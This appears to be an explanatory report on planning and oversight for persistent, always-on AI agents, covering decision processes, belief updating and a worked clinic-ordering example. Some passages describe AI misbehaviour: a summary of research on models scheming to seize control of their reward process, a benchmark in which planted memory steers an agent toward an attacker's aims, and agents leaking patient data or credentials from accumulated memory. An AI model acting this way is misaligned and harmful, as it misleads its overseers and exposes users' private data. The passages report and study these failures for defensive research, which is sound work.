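# Planning and Oversight for AI Agents in Open-Ended, Non-Episodic Deployments

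## Agents and the environments they act in

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Examples include a program that plays chess and one that reads a company's email, books travel and pays invoices. For decades researchers mostly studied agents on short, separate tasks, such as a single game or maze, and reset everything after each one. In 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI released agents that keep working on people's real accounts between conversations and carry notes from one job to the next. Nobody can undo the emails these agents send or the money they spend by resetting the task.

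The deployments in this report are open-ended, meaning they have no fixed end, and non-episodic, meaning that what the agent does in one task affects later ones. Both features complicate planning, which is choosing actions by considering their consequences, and oversight, which is reviewing, approving, pausing or stopping the agent. Much of the theory engineers use for both assumes a simpler environment. An agent's environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on and observes. A 1995 textbook set out a handful of properties that determine how simple an environment is.

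### Agents, rewards and decision processes

Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The definition appears in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook in the field. A robot can sense with cameras and act with motors, while a software agent only receives and sends strings of bits. Russell and Norvig call a single input a percept, though "observation" is now the more common term.

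An agent's next action can depend only on what it has observed so far, so a table that pairs every possible history of observations with an action would describe any agent completely. Russell and Norvig call this a mapping, and most later writers call it a policy. Building an agent from such a table is infeasible (they estimate about $35^{100}$ entries for chess), so the practical problem is to find a short program that acts as a good table would. Even their skeleton of such a program keeps a memory between calls, because it receives only one observation at a time and has to assemble the history itself.

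In Russell and Norvig's account, an outside observer sets the performance measure that defines success for an agent. They warn against choosing it carelessly, because a floor-cleaning agent scored on the dirt it picks up could do well by bringing in a load of dirt every morning. They also want the measure to cover the long run, whether that is one shift or a lifetime, because scoring the cleaner on its first hour would favour agents that start fast and then idle. A rational agent chooses the action with the best expected score, given its observations and built-in knowledge, so it can be rational even when its choices turn out badly. It must still gather information when doing so is worth the effort, such as by looking before crossing a busy road.

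The usual mathematical form of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set $S$ of states, each a complete description of the environment at one moment;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a number that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step that it lies in the future.

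The "Markov" part is the assumption that the current state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, however the agent got there. An agent that sees the state can therefore ignore its history, and a policy $\pi$ reduces to a rule from states to actions. The value of a policy, starting in state $s$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

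The best achievable value satisfies an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

In words: pick the action for which the reward now, plus the discounted average value of wherever the action leads, is largest.

In an invented example of the equation, a small clinic puts an agent in charge of ordering its supplies for a year. By November, 1,000 dollars remain. The agent can place a full order of dressings for 800 dollars, which serves every patient and earns a reward of 10, or a lean order for 500 dollars, which serves most patients and earns 8. There is an even chance of an outbreak in December, when a 500-dollar batch of test kits would earn a further 6. Nothing else in December depends on the choice. The full order leaves too little money for the kits, so it is worth 10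 in total. The lean order leaves enough, so it is worth $8 + \gamma \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = 8 + 3\gamma$. The lean order is therefore worth more over both months whenever $\gamma$ is above two thirds, even though the full order earns more in November.

Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. But $\gamma$ affects how far ahead the agent effectively plans. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a year away still counts for about 59% of its undiscounted value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for about 0.4%, so in January a clinic agent would give almost no weight to supplies running out the following December.

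### Language-model agents

In the agent products of 2026, a large language model chooses the actions. The model has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text, and that is all it can do on its own, so an ordinary program called the harness carries out the actions. The harness sends the model its instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like search a mailbox or submit an order form. If it does, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

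In the older vocabulary, messages and tool results are the observations, tool calls and replies are the actions, and the model and harness together make up the policy, so changing either one changes the policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), which describes its service for running agents and is summarised in AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers set the harness to clear that text periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the clearing no longer served a purpose.

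A model's context window is the most text it can take in at one step, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that a model's performance declines well before then. No foreseeable window would hold all the text from a 24-hour run.

A session is the transcript of messages and tool calls in one stretch of work, and it can be much longer than the model's context window. Anthropic's design stores the session outside the window as an append-only log, so the harness can shorten what the model reads without destroying the record.

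A new session, however, starts blank. Osmani, borrowing from Anthropic, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The environment still carries the effects of earlier sessions. If the agent ordered forty boxes of gloves in one session, the boxes still arrive, and without a note of the order, the agent may order forty more in the next session.

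### Five properties of an environment

Russell and Norvig sort environments by five properties, each of which takes some burden off the designer of an agent.

An environment is *accessible* to an agent if the agent's sensors give it the complete state, and effectively accessible if they detect everything relevant to the choice of action. In either case, the designer can leave out any internal record of the world. A taxi driver's environment is neither. The driver can't see cars in the next lane without checking the mirror, so a free lane and an occupied one look the same but call for different actions. The driver therefore has to keep track of the other cars, and a program in the same position has to do so too. The careful way to do this is with a belief state, which gives each possible state a probability.

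An environment is *deterministic* if the current state and the agents' actions completely determine the next state. If the environment is also accessible, the agent faces no uncertainty. Hidden facts can make a deterministic environment look random, so Russell and Norvig prefer to judge determinism from the agent's point of view. By this standard, poker is deterministic only for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck.

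In an *episodic* environment the agent's experience falls into episodes. In each one it perceives and then acts, and nothing it does affects the episodes that follow, so it need not think ahead. The notation of MDPs makes the saving plain. If the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ do not depend on $a$, the second term in Bellman's equation is the same for every action, and the agent can simply take the highest immediate reward. The answer can change with the level at which one looks: moves within a game of chess affect one another, but each game in a tournament is, by and large, an episode of its own. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use the word for runs that end and start over, which is a different idea.)

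A *static* environment cannot change while the agent deliberates, so the agent can stop observing it and take its time to decide. If the environment stays the same but the agent's score changes as time passes, as in chess with a clock, the textbook calls it *semidynamic*. All other environments are *dynamic*. This property too is relative to the agent. A stock level that changes every few minutes is effectively static for a program that decides in a millisecond, but dynamic for one that takes an hour.

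Lastly, an environment is *discrete* if it has a limited number of distinct, clearly defined percepts and actions. A program can then list its options and compare them one by one, and the sum in Bellman's equation has finitely many terms. Taxi driving is continuous, because speeds and positions can take any value in a range. A digital camera does turn the road into discrete pixels, but a sensible program works at a coarser level, where the values are continuous.

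Russell and Norvig classify ten environments in this way, including the following five.

| Environment | Accessible | Deterministic | Episodic | Static | Discrete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess with a clock | Yes | Yes | No | Semi | Yes |
| Poker | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part-picking robot | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Taxi driving | No | No | No | No | No |
| Refinery controller | No | No | No | No | No |

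The part-picking robot takes parts off a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. Its environment is difficult in four respects but still episodic, presumably because putting a part in the wrong bin does not affect the next part on the belt. The environment of a refinery controller, which opens and closes valves, is not episodic, since a bad adjustment now changes the temperatures and pressures the controller must deal with later.

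Russell and Norvig judge the hardest combination to be inaccessible, nonepisodic, dynamic and continuous. They leave out determinism because most real situations are so complex that a designer has to treat them as nondeterministic anyway. This is an engineering judgement rather than a theorem, and they note that the entries in the table can change with how one conceives of the agent and its environment.

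Later editions of the textbook renamed accessible environments fully observable, inaccessible ones partially observable, and nonepisodic ones sequential. They also added two properties. An environment is multi-agent if it contains others with their own aims, whose success depends on what this agent does, as an opponent's does in chess. It is unknown if the agent (or its designer) does not know the outcomes of actions, or even their probabilities. An environment can be known but only partially observable, as in solitaire, where the player knows every rule but cannot see the face-down cards. It can also be fully observable but unknown, as when a newcomer to a video game may see everything on the screen but not know which button jumps.

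### The persistent agents of 2026

The consumer agents that appeared in 2026 work near the hard end of this classification. Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May. *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (Google, 2026) presents it as an agent that runs in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Users can give it recurring jobs and triggers, such as checking each month's credit card statement for hidden subscription fees. Gizmodo (2026) describes a demonstration in which Spark listed who was bringing what to a block party, in a document that updated whenever a relevant email arrived.

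Meta's Muse followed on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Each user has a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that holds their agent, its browser and their data. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse continues longer jobs after the user closes the app, comes back when something changes or it needs approval, and can act on details the user mentioned only once. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

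OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that make progress between conversations once the user has set a goal, connected the necessary apps and defined what the dot may do on its own. Each dot has its own cloud computer. In late October OpenAI began to let some users text their dot, which shares the same memory across text messages and the app. The Indian Express reports that a dot without a task does background research through the connected apps but can only read in that mode.

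Most of this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their products. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compares the three products and also reports problems. Meta has been testing human contractors who take over phone calls that Muse cannot complete, and Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent. Shivam also mentions more ordinary problems, such as a website changing its layout or a product going out of stock. These are changes in a dynamic environment, which also includes other parties, such as Amazon, that can block the agent.

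*Building always-on agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide for developers from 13 November, explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, though it looks always on to the user. While it sleeps, no model is running and nobody pays for tokens. An event wakes the agent, which does a stretch of work inside a session, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. The cycle repeats indefinitely. Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in such agents to better judgement in recent models and to falling costs. Moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, for example, cut the cost of typical workloads by 40%, and on one benchmark of long coding tasks the cost of each solved task fell by 78%.

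An event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox surround the loop of model and tool calls. A chatbot runs when its user types something, but an always-on agent may have to respond to a schedule, a background job or a webhook (an automatic signal from other software). If each of these called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Every source therefore sends its events to the inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, and a separate worker program picks them up from there. The list records the status of each event, and the system can use it to discard duplicates. Timers wake the agent at set times, memory carries information from one run to the next, permissions limit what the agent may do, and the outbox delivers its work to the user.

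Cloudflare hosts such systems, and its documentation *Long-running agents* draws the same distinction for agents that last days, weeks or months. An agent persists as an identity with stored data. Its database and schedules survive a restart, but variables in working memory and open connections do not.

The 1995 definition of a dynamic environment covers change while the agent deliberates, which may take a language model seconds or minutes. The environment can also change between runs, when an always-on agent may observe nothing for hours or days and the facts in its memory go out of date.

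### The clinic's ordering agent

In the invented clinic, the agent orders gloves, dressings, vaccines and test kits from January to December on a single annual budget. It cannot see the shelves, so it relies on invoices, delivery notices, suppliers' price lists and the stock counts nurses enter every Friday, which occasionally contain mistakes. It can place or cancel an order, ask a nurse for a fresh count, write to the clinic's manager, or do nothing.

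| Property | Does the clinic have it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accessible (fully observable) | No | The count can be a week old, and the suppliers' own stocks are out of sight |
| Deterministic | No | Patient numbers and delivery times vary |
| Episodic | No | Money that the agent spends in March is missing in October |
| Static | No | Prices and stock can change while the agent compares offers, and more so while it sleeps |
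| Discrete | Yes, roughly | Orders consist of whole boxes from a catalogue |
| Single-agent | No | Suppliers set prices and ration scarce goods with their own interests in mind |
| Known | In part | The agent has the budget rules, but nobody has told it how often each supplier delivers late |

The clinic's environment has the hardest combination of properties, except that it is discrete. Discreteness helps less than one might hope, because with 200 items in the catalogue and 0 to 9 boxes of each, there are $10^{200}$ possible orders.

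The clinic could change some of the other answers by spending more. Scanners on every shelf would make the stock close to effectively accessible. Starting each month with a fresh budget and throwing out all leftover stock would make the months nearly separate episodes, like the games in a tournament, but the clinic would waste an unreasonable amount of money on discarded supplies such as gloves.

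In practice, these difficulties occur together. At 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, the event inbox receives an email from a supplier saying that the next delivery of gloves will arrive in nine working days instead of two. The worker program starts a run. The agent's notes list 30 boxes in stock on Friday evening and consumption of 4 boxes per working day, so about 26 should remain, enough for six and a half working days. A second supplier can deliver tomorrow at double the price, but the money would have to come from the clinic's funds for autumn vaccines. Friday's count may also have been wrong. A nurse could recount the stock at eight, but the second supplier may have sold out by then.

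## What it means for a deployment to have no episodes

If the clinic agent's run at 3 a.m. on Tuesday were an episode in the textbook sense, nothing the agent did during it could affect a later run, so it could pay double for fast delivery of the gloves without considering the autumn vaccines. But researchers use the word "episode" in several senses, and an agent can have episodes in one sense but not in another.

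### Episodes, resets and long tasks

The textbook's episodes are independent of one another, and whether an environment has them depends on the size of the unit. In Russell and Norvig's example of a chess tournament, the games are episodes but the moves within them are not. If a player's result is the total number of points and no opponent knows anything about the earlier games, the player gets the best expected total by playing each game as well as possible on its own. In a real tournament, the games may not be independent. A player who needs only a draw in the last round to take first prize should play more cautiously than one who needs a win, and an opponent may have studied the player's earlier games.

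The clinic's orders all draw on one budget, so neither a single order nor a month of orders is an episode. A year is closer to being one if unspent money lapses on 31 December, but leftover stock and the suppliers' opinion of the clinic still carry over into January.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, an episode is a run of steps that ends in a terminal state, such as a win or the exit of a maze. The environment then resets to a standard starting state or to one drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Steps within an episode can depend heavily on one another, as moves in a chess game do, but the starting state of the next episode does not depend on how the last one ended. The reset does not erase what the agent has learned, so the agent can improve over repeated episodes.

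Researchers call a task that goes on without limit a continuing task, and they can describe some tasks as either continuing or episodic. When an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, each fall can count as the end of an episode or as a penalty in one endless run. Under both descriptions, something has to stand the pole up again after it falls.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also use "episode" in another sense. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines it as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimise, which need not match a natural unit such as a game of chess. A model that cares only about reward within the episode has no reason to start a scheme that would bring reward only after the episode ends. If seizing control of its reward process would take any model at least six months,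 such a model with shorter episodes would gain nothing by trying. Carlsmith warns that developers can lengthen the episode by accident. For example, going back and editing old rewards may teach a model to protect its recorded scores indefinitely. The length of a deployment therefore does not show how far ahead the model's goals extend.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) distinguishes long-horizon execution from persistent operation. A long-horizon agent may work for hours or days towards one objective that someone gave it, and then it terminates. For example, an agent might spend a weekend auditing last year's invoices and then shut down for good. In persistent operation, state that matters to later behaviour survives the end of the task. An agent that takes thirty seconds every morning to compare the stock with its own notes is persistent, even though each task is short.

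Shkolnikov argues that developers need to align the continuing system if state from one run carries over into later behaviour. In that case, it is not enough to examine a model's single responses or monitor a whole trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions in a run. The argument is conceptual, and the paper's experiment, in which tiny simulated controllers learn to stay near food, does not test persistence across tasks.

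Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, make nearly the same distinction and add a usable test. They contrast a long-horizon task, which ends when its one objective is resolved, with a "long-lived setting", which spans many objectives. Two tasks belong to the same setting if conditions that one produces, assumes or modifies can affect the other. The clinic's glove orders and vaccine orders pass this test because they share a budget, even if the agent handles them months apart.

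| | What ends one unit | What carries over to the next | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent episode | One round of perceiving and acting, or a larger unit such as a game | Nothing that affects later results | Sorting one part from a conveyor belt |
| Episodic task in reinforcement learning | A terminal state, followed by a reset of the environment | What the agent has learned | One run through a maze |
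| Long-horizon task | The agent reaches its objective or gives up | Possibly nothing | A weekend audit of invoices |
| Persistent operation | Single tasks end, but the operation does not | Memories, permissions, commitments and effects in the world | A year of ordering for the clinic |

### Which agents count as persistent

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of the research on such systems, define an always-on agent as one whose policy at a given time depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. "Persistent agent" is a clearer name for the same thing, because the definition does not require the agent to run all the time. They turn it into three conditions that one can check against a real system:

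- The agent keeps its identity across sessions and restarts, so people can recover it after an interruption and hold it accountable for what it did before.
- It owns durable state about users, tasks, tools or other matters. It can change this state, which outlives the interaction that created it.
- It can use the state in later actions.

When the state is consequential, Ding and colleagues add an obligation they call temporal accountability. The system should record what information each action was based on and why the agent took it, and people should be able to find and repair bad state. An agent that doesn't meet this obligation is still persistent, but it is poorly governed.

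A support chatbot that runs day and night but clears all its state after every request is episodic, because it keeps nothing that could influence a later action. An agent that runs for one minute a day is persistent if its notes from earlier days affect what it does. Writing a log that it never reads does not make an agent persistent.

Even if a model's context window is large enough for a year of the clinic's emails, someone has to supply those emails for each call, and the model keeps none of them when the call ends. Ding and colleagues exclude such a model because it does not select what to preserve. But if the harness saves the transcript of every run and feeds it back in at the start of the next, the window holds the agent's own durable record, and the agent can meet all three conditions without a separate memory system.

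They also exclude agents that only read from a collection of documents that other people maintain. In this arrangement, known as retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the collection and adds relevant passages to the model's input. For example, a clinic agent might look up products in a manufacturer's catalogue. An agent that searches the clinic's mailbox may not be read-only, because the emails it sends are added to the same mailbox it will search later.

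Dou and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their view, an agent that has long-term memory and reuses learned procedures is still not persistent if these serve only the active task. A persistent agent must also maintain the conditions that its tasks share. They call writing one report an episodic task, referring to its limited scope rather than a type of memory. Correcting a preference that should govern all future reports is a "lifecycle task".

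Their standard suits a designer who wants to know what an agent needs to stay useful. The wider definition is better for oversight, because an outdated note can mislead an agent whether or not anything in the system maintains the notes. An agent whose notes are not maintained is probably more dangerous than one whose notes are.

### Why tests of single episodes are not enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ding and colleagues describe the simple case that designers can make for an episodic agent: if the current prompt is clean and the agent has authority for its current tool calls, the agent is well behaved. They argue that this reasoning fails once the agent persists. With the steps written out, the argument is:

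1. What an agent does in a task depends on its model and harness, on what it observes during the task, and on any state it brings from before.
2. If the agent resets after every task, it always brings the same starting state. The past is then irrelevant, and results from single test tasks carry over to similar tasks in deployment.
3. A persistent agent brings whatever state its earlier tasks left behind, and that state can change an action or even authorise it.
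4. Some of these states lead to harmful actions although the prompt is clean and the agent calls only tools it may use.
5. Therefore neither a check of the current prompt and tool calls, nor a set of tests that all begin from the same state, is enough to show that a persistent agent is safe.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tasks, picked at random from the kind the agent will get in deployment, and sees no failures. A failure rate of 0.3% would have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. If the agent is reset before every task, this bound applies equally to the tenth task of the year and the ten-thousandth. The clinic's agent is not reset, so the bound applies only to tasks that begin with the memory the tester used. That memory was presumably empty, and the agent's memory is empty only on its first day.

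Stored state could authorise an action. Ding and colleagues mention a saved preference that fills in the default settings of a tool call, and a stored credential that still works after the user meant it to lapse. Suppose the clinic manager tells the agent in March to skip approval for one urgent order, and the agent notes that urgent orders need no approval. In September a supplier marks a routine offer as urgent and the agent buys. The prompt contains nothing malicious and the agent is allowed to use the order form, yet nobody approved the purchase. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such memory as "silently authoritative" because the agent reuses something temporary as if it were established knowledge.

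In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether such states arise in ordinary use, with no attacker. They could not simply count an agent's violations over time, because the work itself might be getting more sensitive. When they ran an email agent on an Enron mailbox from the period when the company was heading for collapse, violations also accumulated for a version with no memory.

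So they gave the agent the same 40 requests each time and varied only its memory, which they built from the first 200 interactions in a stream of office work, then the first 400, and so on. The agent couldn't save anything from the tests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the response was unsafe, the same model responded safely without memory, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

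The rate of these violations generally rose as the memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, it reached roughly 30 to 50% for memory designs that search broadly through old material, and mostly stayed between 10 and 20% for a design that favours recent material. In one illustration, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and months later puts them into a reply to Patient B, who also has diabetes. The stress test used requests that had already caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot, so its rates are not estimates for everyday use. With randomly sampled requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the memory grew.

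Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that work on a developer's computer. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes, then gave them 20 routine jobs. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents with more notes exposed passwords or other credentials more often, and no agent flagged the problem. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and steepest for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger models of late 2026 may therefore do better, though this cannot be determined from the experiment.

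An attacker can produce such states on purpose. *MemHarmBench* (2026) exposes agents to malicious instructions, removes the instructions, and then gives the agents a legitimate task in a new session that keeps the old memory. The agents often completed the task normally while making critical decisions the way the attacker wanted. Inspecting only the second session's prompt would not have revealed the attack.

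Checks at the time of action can still help, but they have to cover the stored state as well. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares each request with what the agent has retrieved for it, before the agent responds. It caught 97% of the memory-induced violations in the simulated medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office, with many false alarms. Testers can also start tests from memories that differ in age and content. According to *Momento* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of conversations that span several sessions, many agent benchmarks still cover only one session.

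### Wiping the memory

The clinic could bring the episodes back by deleting the agent's memory after every run. The agent would then always begin from the same starting state, and under the three conditions it would no longer be persistent. This would remove some dangers. The attack in *MemHarmBench* works only if the memory survives into the second session, and an agent cannot leak Patient A's notes from a memory that no longer contains them. Wiping the memory is a sensible precaution for a job that needs no history, such as converting invoices to a standard format.

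Wiping an agent's memory between tasks resets the agent but not its environment. Reinforcement learning usually resets the environment and lets the agent keep what it has learned. Episodes are independent only if both are reset, or at least the parts of both that affect later tasks. Let $m_k$ be the agent's memory at the start of task $k$, and $e_k$ the state of the environment. Wiping makes $m_k$ the same for every task, but $e_k$ still depends on everything the agent did in tasks 1 to $k-1$. The wiped agent is therefore episodic by Ding and colleagues' standard. It is nonepisodic by Russell and Norvig's, because what it spent in March still limits its choices in October.

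Even in a benchmark divided into episodes, an agent's actions in one episode can affect the results of a later one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests agents on series of four to six episodes that share a database. In an early episode, a simulated user mentions a fact and forbids the agent to act on it yet. A later episode tests whether the agent can use the fact. In trial runs, some agents issued refunds immediately. The refund was then already in the database when the later episode began, so the agent appeared to succeed whether or not it remembered anything. The researchers changed the scoring to count only results produced during the episode being scored. In the final runs, which comprised 9,940 episodes, the result was already in the database at the start of 22 tests, and the new scoring counted these as failures.

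Outside a benchmark, changing how an agent is scored does not reverse a payment, unsend a message or restore a deleted file. Ding and colleagues point out that such effects often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own what it has changed. Resetting the agent can add to these effects. If it restarts from an earlier checkpoint and repeats a payment request, its model may word the request slightly differently. The receiving system then treats the request as new, and a second payment may go out. Wiping an agent's memory also erases commitments that other people still expect it to keep, such as an agreement to return a faulty batch of test kits to a supplier by Friday.

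The agent may also recover its past from the environment. Shkolnikov mentions slime moulds, which have no brain but navigate by using the trail they leave behind as an external memory. A language model can read richer traces, such as documents, code and database entries. Suppose the clinic's agent once wrote to a supplier that urgent orders need no approval. If the clinic then wipes the agent's memory, the agent can still find that email in a search and mistake it for clinic policy. The clinic could hide the agent's old emails from it, but then the agent would lose track of its open orders.

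### Disposable records

Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that most stored state hardly matters. Few systems can roll back their stored state, perhaps because the agent can overwrite a wrong preference or an old plan. Few track who authorised what, perhaps because the agent serves one user who trusts it. Ding and colleagues accept that their demands do not apply where state is short-lived. But where an agent keeps state and acts on it with real consequences, they hold that designers who leave it ungoverned should justify doing so. They consider the latter case common because working systems store credentials, permissions, preferences and lists of open tasks, and because failures also occur in settings with a single trusted user.

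This seems right, but it leaves designers to separate disposable records from consequential ones, and they may not be able to tell in advance which are which. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an assistant that processes two authorised emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. Its memory system condenses them into a note that European staff receive £15,000 to £25,000 in severance. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000. Both emails were accurate and the note looks disposable, but overwriting it afterwards would not withdraw the promise.

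The clinic can still look for units that are nearly independent, like the games of a tournament, and list what carries over between them. If it clears the agent's memory every 1 January, the list will include unpaid invoices, orders in transit, stock on the shelves, standing permissions and promises to suppliers. Someone has to give the agent that list, and once the agent stores it and acts on it, the clinic has persistent state again.

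## Planning with an incomplete view of the world

The clinic's agent has to decide about the gloves without knowing how many boxes are on the shelf. Bellman's equation gives the best action for a known state, so the agent cannot use it without modifying it.

### Updating a belief

The usual model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers developed it, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought their methods into AI planning. A POMDP has all the parts of an MDP and three more:

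- a set $\Omega$ of possible observations;
- observation probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$, the chance of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- an initial belief $b_0$, which gives each possible starting state a probability.

Suppose the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is now in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s', a, b)\,\Pr(s' \mid a, b)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

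The first factor is just $O(o \mid s', a)$, because the observation depends only on the action and the new state. To get the second factor, the agent adds up all the ways of arriving in $s'$, weighted by how likely it was to be in each old state. The result is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum is a prediction of where the action has led, and multiplying by $O$ corrects the prediction using the observation. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

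Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the robot west. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays put. At first the robot is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. After a move east, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot does not see the goal, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero and the others scale up to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still sees no goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.74, so the robot is fairly sure it is at the east end even though that square looks the same as two others.

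### The tiger problem

The best-known example of a POMDP comes from the same paper. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, with a penalty of 1, but it hears the growl from the correct side only 85% of the time.

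Opening a door at random is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ on average. Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief in "left" rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

So the agent should not open a door yet, even though it knows which one is probably safe. If it listens again and hears the same side, its belief becomes

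$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

and opening is worth about $+6.7$. If the second growl comes from the other side, the belief goes back to 0.5.

A planner that kept only the most probable state would open a door after one growl and lose 6.5 on average. The agent needs to track how uncertain it is as well as its best guess.

How long the agent should listen before opening a door depends on whether the game continues afterward. If the game ends there and the agent does not discount, it should listen until it has heard the tiger on one side three more times than on the other. This takes 4.2 listens on average and gives an average net reward of about 5.2, compared with 4.0 for stopping at a lead of two. In the original problem, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues, so listening longer delays the next reward. Counting the step that opens the door, a lead of two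 yields about 1.08 per step and a lead of three only 0.98. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for the endless game with discounting and also arrived at a lead of two.

### The value of information

The value of an observation is the expected improvement in the agent's later decisions. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) includes the standard theorem that extra information cannot lower the value an optimal decision-maker can attain. The effort of gathering the information can still outweigh its benefit.

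An agent that looks only one observation ahead can choose the wrong action. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem could also walk away with a reward of zero. After one growl, opening either door would still have a negative expected reward, so the agent would walk away anyway. Since each listen lowers its reward by 1, an agent that judged each listen by itself would never listen. But two growls match 74.5% of the time, and opening a door then has an expected reward of 6.7. A plan to listen twice and open a door only if the growls match has an expected reward of about 3, after subtracting 1 for each listen.

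The clinic's agent has a similar choice. Say there is a 10% chance that the nurse typed 30 instead of 10 on Friday, in which case the gloves will run out on Wednesday. Fast delivery costs an extra 400 dollars, and running out would cost 3,000 in cancelled appointments. If the first count was right, the clinic has time to find a cheaper supplier. Ordering now costs 400, and waiting without checking costs 300 on average. Asking a nurse to recount at eight takes 20 dollars' worth of time, and the agent then orders only if the shelf is nearly empty. Even with a one-in-four chance that the second supplier has sold out by then, the expected cost is

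$$20 + 0.1 \times (0.75 \times 400 + 0.25 \times 3000) = 125$$

so the agent should ask.

In a POMDP, asking a question is an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that actions generally both change the world and provide information. For example, asking the nurse uses working time, and placing an order reveals whether the supplier has stock.

### Why the belief is enough, and what that assumes

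An agent that has computed its belief correctly can discard its history without losing any reward. Under the Markov assumption, the past affects the future only through the current state, and the belief contains everything the agent can learn from the past about that state. The agent can compute its next belief from the current one, its latest action and the new observation. In the tiger problem, hearing "left, left" and hearing "left, right, left, left" both lead to a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, so the best action is the same.

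The agent can therefore treat beliefs as if they were states. This turns the problem into an MDP that it observes fully, with its own Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \left[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, V^*(b_{a,o}) \right]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the reward looks strange because the agent seems to earn it just for believing it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs match the true probabilities because the agent computes them from a correct model of the environment.

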